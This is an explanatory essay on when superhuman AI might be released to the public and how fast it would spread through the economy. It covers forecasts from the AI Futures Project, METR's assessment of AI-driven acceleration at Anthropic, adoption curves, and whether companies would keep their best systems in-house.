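# When superhuman AI might be released to the public, and how fast it would spread through markets

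## What has to happen between building a superhuman AI and its use across the economy?

Superhuman AI is artificial intelligence that outperforms the best human experts, either in one field or at nearly all tasks. The first kind has existed for years. AlphaGo, a program from the company DeepMind, overtook the best human Go players in the 2010s. Nobody has built the second kind yet. If somebody does, it is unclear when ordinary customers could use it, or how long firms and households would take to make it part of their work.

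Neither has a simple answer, because a technology has no single date of arrival. A model that beats every expert may spend months inside the company that trained it. Once on sale, it may win millions of customers who use it for very little. A new AI system typically goes through something like these stages:

1. The system exists. Its developer has trained a model with the capability in question, though tests may take a while to confirm it.
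2. The developer uses it for its own work, for instance to write code or run experiments for the next model. This is internal deployment.
3. Selected outsiders get it. Under this arrangement, known as trusted access, the developer vets organisations and lets in only those that pass.
4. Anyone can buy it, through an app or a programming interface (a channel by which a customer's own software sends requests to the model). This is general release.
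5. Many firms and households adopt it, in the minimal sense that they use it at all.
6. Adopters use it for much of their work. Their intensity of use is high.
7. The market reaches saturation: nearly everyone who will ever adopt the system has done so.

The release lag is the time from a system's internal deployment to its general release, and diffusion is its spread after that. The developer controls the release, sometimes under pressure from a government. Millions of firms and households then decide separately whether to adopt the system, each with its own budget, habits and legal concerns. How long companies hold back their models is therefore a poor guide to how fast customers will adopt them.

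Developers can also change the order of these steps or skip some, including trusted access. If a developer publishes an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, outsiders can have it on their own computers within a day. A developer may also keep a system in-house and never sell it.

### RAND's three stages

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), from the research organisation RAND, divides this chain into three broader stages. Capability existence comes when a system first has a given ability, probably inside the company that developed it. Operational deployment comes when that ability is part of widely used products or workflows but has not yet had broad effects. The onset of societal transformation comes when AI measurably affects productivity, labour markets, national security or geopolitics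 on a significant scale.

This distinction explains much of the apparent disagreement between forecasts. Computer scientists usually forecast capability, while economists usually forecast economic change. Suppose a researcher predicts artificial general intelligence (AGI, loosely, AI with human-level ability across most cognitive work) by 2030, and an economist predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045. Sarma and colleagues point out that both may be right. Different stages also matter to different people. Safety officials need to watch the first stage, because a dangerous capability can do harm before many people have access to it. Education and labour ministries can focus on the later stages.

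The three stages are too few, however, to track public availability. A model has passed the first stage but not reached the second whether a company uses it only in-house, forty hospitals are trying it out, or it went on general sale this morning. All the dates a would-be customer cares about fall between those two stages. Sarma and colleagues do note that legal, regulatory or strategic constraints may keep a system inside its developer for some time. They also warn against assuming that the long historical gaps between stages will hold for AI, since cloud software can reach users almost at once and a capable enough system might help with its own deployment.

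Everyday talk about AI "timelines" has the same gap. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) lists six events that people may mean by the word. They range from the first system with some particular capability to human extinction, but do not include general release.

### How capable is superhuman?

Forecasters have mostly replaced the single term AGI with more exact levels of capability. The levels relevant here appear in the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a mathematical forecast of how AI might come to automate its own development.

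The lowest is the Automated Coder (AC). In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) place it at the point where the leading AI company would rather lose its human programmers than its coding AIs. Their formal test is slightly stricter and requires the company to move as fast with AI and no human coders as it would with human coders and no AI, while the AI uses at most 5% of the company's compute (processing power).

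The next milestone is the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR). *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) roughly defines this as the point at which a company would rather rely solely on AI researchers than on a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. A SAR has the abilities of an AC plus research taste, the skill of choosing directions, picking experiments and learning from the results. It must match the top human researcher at this skill on 1% of the company's compute. Neither definition requires the system to be good at law, sales or accounting.

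Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) equals or beats the leading human specialists in nearly every kind of mental work. The AI Futures Project tests this by asking whether the system could fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States if it were placed in the present day with the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare. It doesn't have to do all of these jobs at once, which might take more chips than exist, but it must be able to do any tenth of them using half of the country's AI-relevant compute.

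That test concerns what the system could do, so a TED-AI can exist while people still hold every one of those jobs. It also assumes a rich, willing employer with three months to set things up, and real customers may lack the money, the willingness or the time. Lifland and colleagues give a 35–65% chance of TED-AI before 2028, but they are forecasting the ability to automate white-collar work, and employers would still have to put the system to use.

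Superintelligence is the highest level: AI that is much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. The AI Futures Project defines "much better" to mean that the gap between the AI and the best human is twice the gap between the best human and the median professional. Both gaps are measured in standard deviations, a statistical unit of distance from the middle of a population. If the best human is 4 standard deviations above the median, a superintelligence is 12 above it. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) defines superintelligence differently, as AI that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010, while taking perhaps a tenth of the time.

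These choices change forecasts a lot. The blog Planned Obsolescence says that for someone who expects powerful AI within a few years, changing the definition can easily double or triple the median forecast. In a large survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues discuss, the median dates for machines outperforming humans at every task and for the full automation of labour were 69 years apart.

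A system can also be far above human level in one field and still fall far short of TED-AI. Genewein and colleagues mention an AI-constructed proof of finite-time blowup for the forced Navier–Stokes problem, which showed that the equations for a fluid under an outside push can reach infinite values in a finite time. This is superhuman mathematics, but the problem was completely stated and a reader can check the answer line by line. Handling insurance claims has neither advantage. The worker must remember what a client said in March, notice that two instructions conflict, and judge when to call the manager. Skill with differential equations helps little with these tasks. Replacing every mathematician would also add little to the TED-AI count, since very few remote workers are mathematicians.

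Sarma and colleagues cite a test that shows this unevenness. It scores AI on ten areas of human cognition, and GPT-5, OpenAI's 2025 model, reached 57% overall, with serious deficits in areas such as long-term memory. Models have improved a great deal since then, but Genewein and colleagues still describe today's systems as superhuman in many respects and not yet general enough, and they say further progress may be just as uneven. So a claim that superhuman AI is on sale could be true but concern only a small part of the economy.

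### The S-shaped curve

Adoption after general release is usually described as an S-shaped curve. Few people use a new product at first, then adoption speeds up, then it slows as fewer non-users remain. In the classic study, *Hybrid Corn*, Griliches (1957) fitted such curves to the use of hybrid maize seed across American states and farming districts. He summarized the differences between places with three numbers: when adoption began, how fast it went, and the level at which it stopped. Griliches (1960) found the same shape for combines and other farm machinery, and reported that doctors' use of new drugs followed a similar pattern.

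The curve in question is the logistic:

share(t) = ceiling / (1 + exp(−k(t − t0)))

Here share(t) is the fraction of possible users who have adopted the product by time t, in years. The ceiling is the share at which adoption levels off, which may be well under 100%. The midpoint t0 is the date at which adoption reaches half the ceiling, the constant k sets the speed, and exp is the exponential function. Growth depends on both how many people already use the product, since others can copy them, and how many are left to persuade. The share grows each year at a rate of k × share × (1 − share/ceiling).

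To see how long diffusion takes, write p for the fraction of the ceiling reached so far, so that p = share/ceiling. Rearranging the formula gives

t − t0 = (1/k) × ln(p / (1 − p))

where ln is the natural logarithm. At p = 0.9 the logarithm is ln 9, or about 2.2. At p = 0.1 it is about −2.2. The time between the two is therefore 2 × ln 9 / k, which is about 4.4/k years. A product that takes 30 years to go from 10% to 90% of its ceiling has a k of about 0.15. One that takes 5 years has a k of about 0.88.

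| | 30-year diffusion | 5-year diffusion |
|---|---|---|
| k | about 0.15 | about 0.88 |
| Yearly growth in users while the product is still rare | 16% | 140% |
| Progress per year at the midpoint, as a share of the ceiling | 3.7% | 22% |
| Time from 1% to 10% of the ceiling | 16 years | 2.7 years |

As the last row shows, measuring from 10% to 90% omits the slow start, which lasts 16 years on the slower curve. *The ‘b’s’ Knees* (Levinson, 2026) shows that several other rules for dating the phases of a logistic curve amount to choosing different percentages of the ceiling. Under a 15%-to-85% rule, the 30-year diffusion above lasts 24 years. Under a rule based on the curve's third derivative, which works out at roughly 21% to 79%, it lasts 18. Two analysts who agree on how a technology will spread could therefore quote 18 and 30 years for it.

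Delaying release shifts the whole adoption curve later but does not change the growth rate k. The delay matters less if diffusion is slow. Holding a model back for a year adds 20% to a five-year diffusion, but only about 3% to a thirty-year one.

A few years of early, rapid growth can give a fairly good estimate of k without showing whether the product will end up with 30% of the market or 60%. Long before its midpoint, a logistic curve is almost indistinguishable from exponential growth, so a curve with twice the ceiling and a later midpoint fits the same data. With a k of 0.88, that midpoint would be only about nine and a half months later.

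### What the curve leaves out

The formula assumes that the product stays the same. Hybrid seed did change over the years, but AI developers replace their models within months. Most surveys already count a firm that bought a chatbot in 2024 as a user of AI, so they will show no change when it switches to a superhuman model. The assumption was a simplification even in farming. In *Incorporating Technological Change in Diffusion Models*, Knudson (1991) studied semi-dwarf wheat in the United States with a model in which the technology could change, the adoption ceiling could move and farmers could drop the new varieties. This model fitted the data better than the standard logistic.

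A moving ceiling on adoption matters especially for AI, because each gain in capability adds tasks that a firm could hand over. *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (Chen, 2026), a stress test of what fast AI adoption might do to the economy, accounts for this by multiplying the share of all tasks that AI could technically perform by the share of those tasks that firms have actually automated, which follows a logistic curve. With long-run values of 60% and 80%, AI ends up doing 48% of tasks. Both values are assumptions, and the 60% rests partly on studies of 2023 language models. A TED-AI would raise that first share for nearly all desk work, while firms were still automating the tasks that earlier AI could do.

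The spread of AI also depends on how intensively firms use it. If 80% of firms use AI, each for 5% of its work, adoption looks close to complete, yet AI does only 4% of the work. Nearly all firms could be using AI decades before it does nearly all the work, if it ever does. A logistic curve describes the number of adopters well, but not how much they use the product. *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* (Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, 2006) covers about 115 technologies in more than 150 countries over 200 years, and finds that their spread doesn't follow a logistic curve once the measure includes intensity of use. This is a problem for Chen's curve, because it tracks the share of tasks automated, which is a measure of intensity.

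A country can catch up on one kind of spread while falling behind on the other. *If Technology has Arrived Everywhere, why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2014) followed 25 major technologies over two centuries. It found that poor countries came closer to rich ones in how soon they first adopted a technology, but fell further behind in how widely they eventually used it.

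## When do forecasters expect superhuman AI, and do their dates refer to its release?

The best-known forecasts of superhuman AI predict when it will exist but not when it will be released. The AI Futures Project now expects a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) in 2027, but a company could build one without selling it. The same is true of the Automated Coder (AC) and Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI). In the project's scenario *AI 2027*, the leading company sells the public a weaker model than the one it uses itself.

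Customers would get access at the forecast date plus the release lag, and nobody knows how long that lag will be for a system this capable.

### How the AI Futures Project's dates have moved

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, depicted AI taking over AI research during 2027, but most of its authors expected slower progress. One of them, the blogger Scott Alexander, wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that Daniel Kokotajlo had moved his median for an intelligence explosion from 2027 to 2028 while they were working on the scenario. In an intelligence explosion, AI rapidly speeds up its own improvement, and the median is the date by which a forecaster sees a 50% chance of that happening. Kokotajlo still thought 2027 was the most likely year. Other authors had medians as late as the early 2030s, and Alexander suggested treating the scenario as roughly the 80th percentile for speed.

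The dates then moved later, and in 2026 they came forward again at every update.

| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Intelligence explosion | 2028 | – |
| December 2025 | AC | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | AC | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | AC | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | SAR | 2027 | 2027 |

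The last change is larger than it looks because a SAR is harder to reach than an AC and should arrive later, yet the authors now expect a SAR by about the time Kokotajlo had expected an AC. Before November, Kokotajlo gave even odds of a SAR before 2029, and Eli Lifland's median was about 2030.

The April revision was based mostly on work by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of the software tasks it can complete at a given success rate, counted in the time a skilled person would need. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains that Kokotajlo had cut his estimate of how long this horizon takes to double from 5.5 months to 4. Because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him, he also lowered the horizon he required for an AC, at 80% reliability, from three years to one. If the horizon doubles every four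 months, the second change alone makes the date about six months earlier.

This shows how much depended on a threshold that nobody can observe. By August, Lifland and colleagues were calling it a huge weakness that they didn't know which time horizon corresponds to an AC, or whether any finite one does. They added two other methods. One uses AI companies' revenue, and the other, their favourite, uses coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes software engineers. All three methods gave similar dates.

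The simple version of the uplift method assumes that the extra speed due to AI, which is the uplift minus 1, doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo put the present uplift at 2x, the doubling time at five months and the uplift of an AC at 20x. The extra speed must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Counting from August 2026, the AC arrives in May 2028.

The result depends a lot on the starting value. A METR trial measured an uplift of between 1.04x and 1.2x, which METR thought too low because developers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. In Anthropic's April survey of its own staff, the average reported uplift was 4x. The same calculation gives May 2029 if the true figure in August was 1.2x, and September 2027 if it was 4x.

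The forecasters said they were very uncertain. Lifland gave a 10% chance of an AC by June 2027 and a 10% chance that it would come after October 2070. Kokotajlo's corresponding dates were January 2027 and April 2030. All of these forecasts assumed that companies would go as fast as technically feasible.

### The November forecast, step by step

In November the authors changed their minds, mainly because of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR staff had spent 11 weeks examining internal data at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though its staff would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times.

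The main public evidence for this is Anthropic's version of an index, developed by the research group Epoch AI, that combines benchmark scores. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen at an estimated 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the speedup.

Some of these models haven't been released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three, whose training runs finished in July, August–September and September–October 2026. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump, at the model Mythos, and an otherwise unchanged rate of progress. Adding the internal models to the graph rules out that reading. The evidence for the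 shortest forecasts therefore comes partly from systems that customers can't use, and people who track only released models would notice an acceleration late.

METR's best guess was that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, summarizes the reasoning that METR could share, which is that a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration but can't explain why it has lasted. METR also had interviews and informal staff polls. According to The Indian Express, users of Anthropic's best internal model rated themselves around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5.

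Self-reports like these are weak evidence, as METR argued in May when it reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report. It criticised a staff survey for its small sample and framing, and noted that METR's own research had found it hard to get calibrated answers to such questions. In the November assessment, METR again called the staff reports hard to interpret.

Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project estimate that METR's findings imply a 1.7x speed-up of overall progress due to AI. Attributing 80% of a doubling to AI gives a similar figure, since 2 to the power 0.8 is about 1.74. With the same 80% share, METR's range of 1.3x to 3x would imply a speed-up of about 1.2x to 2.4x.

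A 1.7x speed-up of progress is also a much larger effect than making employees 1.7 times as productive, because research depends not only on labour but also on computing power, which doesn't increase when employees work faster.

The authors then estimated the arrival of a SAR in six ways.

| Method | How it works | SAR arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Research taste | Extends the recent pace of AI progress in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
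| Labour uplift | Extends self-reported productivity gains exponentially | mid-2028 |
| Automation levels | Extends an Anthropic graph of how far AI has automated its research tasks | late 2027 |
| Uplift per benchmark point | Extends the growing speed-up that comes with each extra point on Epoch's index | July or December 2027 |
| Toy model by the researcher Tom Davidson | Assumes that AI can keep accelerating progress through better software alone | some time in 2027 |
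| Filtered AI Futures Model | Keeps only the simulated futures that match METR's estimates | February 2027 |

When a method gives two dates, each depends on a different assumption. The uplift per benchmark point gives December if the productivity reports are accurate, and July if AI was doing no meaningful automation a year ago and all the speed-up has come since.

The filtered model gives the earliest date. The full AI Futures Model simulates many possible futures, each with different values for its uncertain parameters. The filtered model keeps only the futures in which AI was speeding up progress by 1.7x in November 2026 and takes their median SAR date. This date is earlier than the straight-line method's because AI in these futures usually has good research taste already (in the median case it matched a median researcher in September), and because the model lets automation speed up further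 progress. The date moves later if the selected futures must also match a speed-up of only 1.2x in May.

The February 2027 date deserves less trust than its source, a detailed model, might suggest. Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had put the chance of a speed-up of 1.7x or more by November below 4%. The filtered date therefore comes from simulations that the authors had thought very unlikely. Those simulations may be right, but the model may also be wrong in a way that none of its simulations captures, and selecting the ones that match wouldn't fix that. The authors looked for the cause of the error but reached no strong conclusions.

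The six dates are also not independent. Most of them rely on Anthropic's measurements, its staff's reports or METR's inferences from both, so a mistake there would move several dates at once. Lifland and colleagues admit that self-reported uplift may be too optimistic, but they think a plain exponential is too cautious because it leaves out automation. They published quickly and warn of possible modelling errors, though they think these are very unlikely to change the main conclusions.

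Outsiders can do little to check the central number, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR concedes that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would give away commercial secrets and show other companies how to go faster. He agreed that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research but thought it hard to say exactly how much.

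METR says it could have misjudged the acceleration in either direction. It may have understated it, since some growth rates have risen again recently. It may have overstated it by giving too little weight to causes other than AI, by using an index that favours tasks with checkable answers, or by comparing today with a period when Anthropic was improving unusually slowly, which would make an ordinary pace look like an acceleration.

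The November dates also assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, and Anthropic has since made a modest one. Tech Trenches' sceptical blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* quotes a 30 November essay in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says the company has moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January and will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to build the next. A six-week delay is small compared with the 16 months between the earliest and latest dates in the table. Amodei also wants a law that would make every leading company wait 60 to 90 days. If companies keep finishing a strong model every month or two, as Anthropic did in the summer and autumn, waiting that long for each one could change the forecast much more.

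### The record of AI 2027

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked the numerical predictions that *AI 2027* made for 2025. They compared the pace of progress on each measure with the scenario's and found that, overall, progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. By July 2026, with more data, they put it nearer 75%, and in August they gave a range of 70–90%.

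The average combines very different results. The scenario predicted that models would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs. The best actual score was 74.5%, so models made only about a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's revenue was slightly higher than predicted, at about $20 billion a year instead of $18 billion. The company reached a $500 billion valuation about four months later than predicted.

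The most important measure for a forecast about automated research is how much AI speeds up AI research, and this was well behind. A post on the blog Second Thoughts objects that the overall 65% figure mostly reflects benchmark scores and data centre construction, while the speed-up from AI was only 17% of what the scenario had predicted. Lifland and Kokotajlo had acknowledged the shortfall and attributed it mainly to having greatly overestimated how much AI was helping in early 2025.

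Nine months after that grading, the authors estimated that the AI-driven acceleration was five months ahead of the scenario. It had previously been the scenario's least accurate prediction. AI research may really have sped up that much in 2026, but people who estimate this speed-up have had to revise their numbers sharply more than once, and the November forecast depends on this estimate more than on any other.

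The grading also produced a forecast. At 65% of the predicted pace, the scenario would go from full coding automation to superintelligence between late 2027 and mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo moved that range to between mid-2028 and mid-2030 to allow for slower growth in computing power and staff. Their forecast remains a reasonable guide for anyone who doubts METR's estimate, since it doesn't rely on Anthropic's private data.

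### Other forecasters and company leaders

Mowshowitz agrees with the direction of the November update but thinks some people are overreacting. He puts the chance of a SAR in 2027 at a little under 50%, and would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028, even without a slowdown. Nextgov/FCW reported in November 2026 that the forecasting group Sentinel had moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. These forecasts, too, are about what AI will be able to do, so customers can learn little from them about when they could buy it.

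A long-running question on the forecasting site Metaculus comes closer to public availability. Forecasters predict when the first general AI system will be "devised, tested, and publicly announced". The system must pass a long conversation test against judges who are trying to expose it as an AI, answer expert questions in many fields, solve programming problems and direct a robot in assembling a complicated model car. A company could meet the announcement condition without selling the system to anyone, either by demonstrating it or by credibly stating that it can do all this.

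If a company secretly built a qualifying system, the Metaculus question would stay open, but the AI Futures Project would count a secret SAR or TED-AI. A TED-AI that was very bad at controlling robots would also fail to meet the Metaculus criteria, even if every office in the country could use it. The two sets of dates therefore estimate different events, though people often compare them as rival estimates of the same one.

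Company leaders mostly talk about AI that improves itself, which again happens inside the company:

- OpenAI is aiming for an AI researcher that can advance deep learning by March 2028, as The Indian Express reports.
- The Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark puts the chance of fully autonomous self-improvement before the end of 2028 at around 60%, according to a summary on the website Mentat.
- Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, mentions an Anthropic co-founder who thinks AI could be improving itself without humans as soon as 2027.
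- Amodei wrote on 30 November that AI cannot yet build its own successor but may be able to "in the near future".

Google's leaders said that AI was starting to speed up its own development, but they gave no date for superhuman AI. *2027*, by the blogger therandomarchivist, quotes the co-founder Sergey Brin saying on 14 October 2026 that the company was "starting to get onto that RSI treadmill" (RSI is recursive self-improvement). Two weeks later the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors that AI was already speeding up both training and release, and that he expected more of this over the next year. His remark about release concerned how often Google can bring out models, but a company can release models more often while keeping back its best one.

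The people making these statements know about unreleased systems, but they also have shares to sell and staff to recruit. The AI Futures Project sensibly gives their statements a little weight. It reasons that if nobody at the AI companies expected an AC by 2029, that would be good evidence against one, so some people there expecting it must count slightly in favour. Ordinary employees have less to gain from hype. More than 1,300 of them signed an open letter in the summer of 2026 asking the US government to help develop ways to pace automated AI research. In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Fist and Khan read the letter as an implicit claim that the companies are close to fully automating that research.

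### Doubts about the evidence

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that the acceleration means what the forecasters think. On his blog Overcoming Bias in November 2026, he writes that METR's result could instead reflect a one-time jump, companies tuning their models to the benchmarks, or a shift of training compute towards reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts.

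The one-time jump has a precedent. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* compared curves by how well each predicted results that were not used to fit it, and found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures. The cause seemed to be reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. A new technique can therefore make the trend steeper without any AI doing research.

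METR's evidence partly resolves this. Its staff ruled out faster growth in training compute as an explanation, though a company could still change how it divides that compute between kinds of training. They also accept that causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025. They argue that AI is now the main cause, since one improvement could hardly explain a faster pace that has continued for a year. But several improvements in a row could explain it, and Anthropic redacted the evidence that might settle the matter.

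Hanson's deeper objection would stand even if METR were right. AI has improved fastest at mathematics and coding, where a computer can check the answers, and he doubts that these skills carry over to most jobs. He thinks smarter humans are smarter mostly because they have better brain hardware, rather than because they have found a few general tricks for learning everything. If AI has no such tricks either, a system that transforms its own field would still have to learn most other work piece by piece.

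This is a much bigger problem for TED-AI than for a SAR. An AI researcher has to write code and run experiments, which is roughly what current systems are good at, though research also takes taste, which is hard to grade. A TED-AI has to do nearly everybody's desk job. The forecasters expect TED-AI to follow a SAR quickly because, as Mowshowitz explains, a company with a SAR can use it to build better AI. Whether that works depends on Hanson's question of whether a few methods of learning suffice for most tasks. If they do, automated researchers might find them fast, but if each occupation needs its own data and long practice, even excellent researchers would have to wait for those.

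Hanson also notes that if AI made programmers much more productive, economists would expect total spending on their wages to rise, and it has not noticeably done so. One commenter replied that many engineers had seen how useful AI agents were only about a year earlier, so most employers had not yet been through an annual review or hiring plan that took this into account. Another pointed out that a programmer who uses AI to rewrite a library still has to persuade colleagues to approve the change, and trust in AI may grow more slowly than its capability.

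Both replies are fair. A third is that much of METR's evidence concerns models that only Anthropic's own staff could use, so they cannot have affected what other firms pay their programmers. Wages can show how useful released AI has been to employers, but they are a poor way to detect an acceleration inside one company.

Hanson adds that AI companies' revenue from customers has levelled off far below what would justify their spending. Earlier in the year, though, revenue at the leading AI companies had overtaken the prediction in *AI 2027*, according to a comment at Second Thoughts apparently written by one of the scenario's authors. If revenue has since stalled, that would count particularly against the AI Futures Project's revenue-based method, which extends the revenue trend.

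Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares the forecasts with data that OpenAI and Google have published on how their own staff use AI. Real work is messier than benchmark tasks, and AI can handle only much shorter pieces of it. From June to October 2026, the length of task that AI could complete at OpenAI with 80% success grew far more slowly than *AI 2027* or an extension of METR's chart would predict. Hanania's *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think* uses Naam's comparison to argue for trusting market indicators over such charts.

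Naam's data give a strong reason to doubt forecasts that extrapolate time horizons. The AI Futures Project relied on that method in April but had added others by August. The data bear less directly on the November forecast, which starts from a measured acceleration at Anthropic. But that measurement also uses benchmarks, and if benchmark gains overstate real research gains at OpenAI, they may do so elsewhere. Naam uses little or no Anthropic data because the company has not released figures of the same detail and quality. McCandlish has promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis of its speed.

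## Would the first superhuman systems be offered to the public at all?

A company that builds a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) can sell access to it, keep it for its own research, or do some of both. Both uses need the same chips. Using them to serve customers earns money now, while using them to run automated researchers may help the company build a better model sooner. Selling access also ends the company's exclusive use of the system, since its rivals can buy access too.

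*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, predicts that companies will use a growing number of systems only in-house and never release some of them. AI researchers are an AI company's scarcest and most valuable labour, so automating their work could soon be worth more than selling licences. And if the first company to reach human-level AI wins most of the market, a company has little reason to sell its rivals the tools for getting there. By its own account, the report has limited evidence that this has already begun. Most of its examples are models, such as OpenAI's GPT-4, that a company held back for some months before release.

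A company can use a model in-house and also sell it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) quotes Anthropic's Dario Amodei saying that Claude plays a "very active role in designing the next Claude", and Anthropic also sells Claude to the public. Because the two uses can overlap, *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) disagrees with Apollo's definition of internal deployment, which covers only systems reserved for the developer, and calls those systems "unreleased models" instead. It is still unclear whether a company would sell the model that is best at AI research or keep it and sell a weaker one.

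### What 25 researchers expected

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, asked researchers whether the first superhuman systems would be offered to the public. They invited 182 researchers and interviewed the 25 who agreed, in August and September 2025. They found seven of the 25 through papers on self-improving AI or automated research, eight through workshops at machine-learning conferences, and ten through professional contacts and the recommendations of earlier interviewees. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, and five worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits.

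The interviewers asked participants whether organisations would deploy AI models that could significantly accelerate AI research or keep them internal. Field alone identified the recurring arguments in the transcripts. The team used Claude to classify each anonymised transcript separately as expecting internal use, expecting public release, conditional, or unclear. Of the twenty participants who addressed the question clearly, ten expected companies to keep the models internal, four expected public release, and six gave more nuanced answers, such as that it would vary by company.

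The paper's abstract gives a different count, with 17 of the 25 expecting companies or governments to increasingly reserve advanced coding and research systems for internal use. Field and colleagues don't reconcile this with the count of ten in 20. Adding the six nuanced answers to the ten gives only 16, so the 17 must include at least one person whom the other count placed under public release or left out. The abstract's wording is also looser, since someone could expect companies to reserve more of their systems and still sell this one. The count of ten in 20 is safer to use because the paper prints the question and an example of the coding instructions.

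Neither figure is a reliable estimate for AI researchers in general. Even if the 20 had been a random sample, the 95% confidence intervals would be wide, at 27% to 73% for the share expecting internal use and 6% to 44% for public release. The sample also wasn't random. About 86% of those invited did not take part, and people willing to spend up to an hour on self-improving AI probably take it more seriously than their colleagues do. No second reader checked Field's coding of the arguments.

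The interviewers' definition of the relevant AI also makes the predictions hard to interpret. It covered systems able to "meaningfully contribute" to developing frontier models. Companies already sell such systems, including Claude, so the most common prediction, read literally, was wrong. The participants probably had something closer to a SAR in mind. Nobody has yet had to decide whether to sell one of those, so the participants' arguments are more useful than their votes.

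### Reasons to keep it

The most common argument for withholding the first superhuman systems, which came up in 12 transcripts, is that releasing them would help a company's competitors. A rival that rents an automated researcher can use it to catch up with the seller.

How much a company gains by withholding its system depends on its lead. If five companies have equally good systems, one that refuses to sell puts the others at almost no disadvantage. Big Technology's *When Artificial Intelligence Is Too Valuable To Sell* argues that the temptation to withhold is greatest for a company with a narrow lead, which could use its best model to build software that rivals can't match. A company could also sell to everyone except its rivals. According to Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers*, each major model provider already has a policy that lets it cut off competing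 app developers. Rival AI companies could get around a ban by buying through intermediaries, but a ban would cost the seller far less revenue than refusing all customers.

*How the AI Labs Make Profit (Maybe, Eventually)* extends the argument beyond research. It claims that in trading and some other fields, the total value of an edge is inversely proportional to the number of firms that have it. An edge worth $100 million to one firm would be worth $10 million in total to ten, or $1 million each. A company whose AI could beat the stock market would therefore be foolish to rent it out. Most work isn't like that, though. For example, a hospital's scheduling system is just as useful if a nearby hospital has one too.

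Ten transcripts mention scarce computing power. One participant suggested that "$100,000 in compute resources might be worth $1,000,000" of AI researchers' pay. At that rate, a company would earn more by selling that computing power than by using it for AI research only if customers paid more than $1 million, ten times what it cost. Few companies could charge that much while rivals offered similar models.

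But the company would soon have no salaries left to save. Suppose it spends $2 billion a year on researchers and $20 billion on computing. At the participant's rate, $200 million of computing, or 1% of the computing budget, would replace the entire research staff. We can therefore learn little from the example about what to do with the other 99%.

More research would still be valuable, even if the company would never have hired people to do it. But each extra batch probably adds less, partly because automated researchers also need chips for their experiments. The company should keep adding computing to research until another $100,000 of computing is worth less in research than customers would pay for it. The table shows where that point comes if an extra $100,000 of computing is worth $1 million when research has 1% of the budget, and its value then falls at one of two assumed rates.

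| Customers pay, per $100,000 of computing | Value falls in proportion to spending | Value falls with the square root of spending |
|---|---|---|
| $300,000 | sell after 3% | sell after 11% |
| $150,000 | sell after 7% | sell after 44% |

These rates are invented, but they show that a company could value its own research very highly and still have most of its chips free for customers or training. *AI 2027* assumes something similar. In June 2027 its fictional leading company, OpenBrain, runs 250,000 automated coders on 6% of its computing and uses another 25% for experiments.

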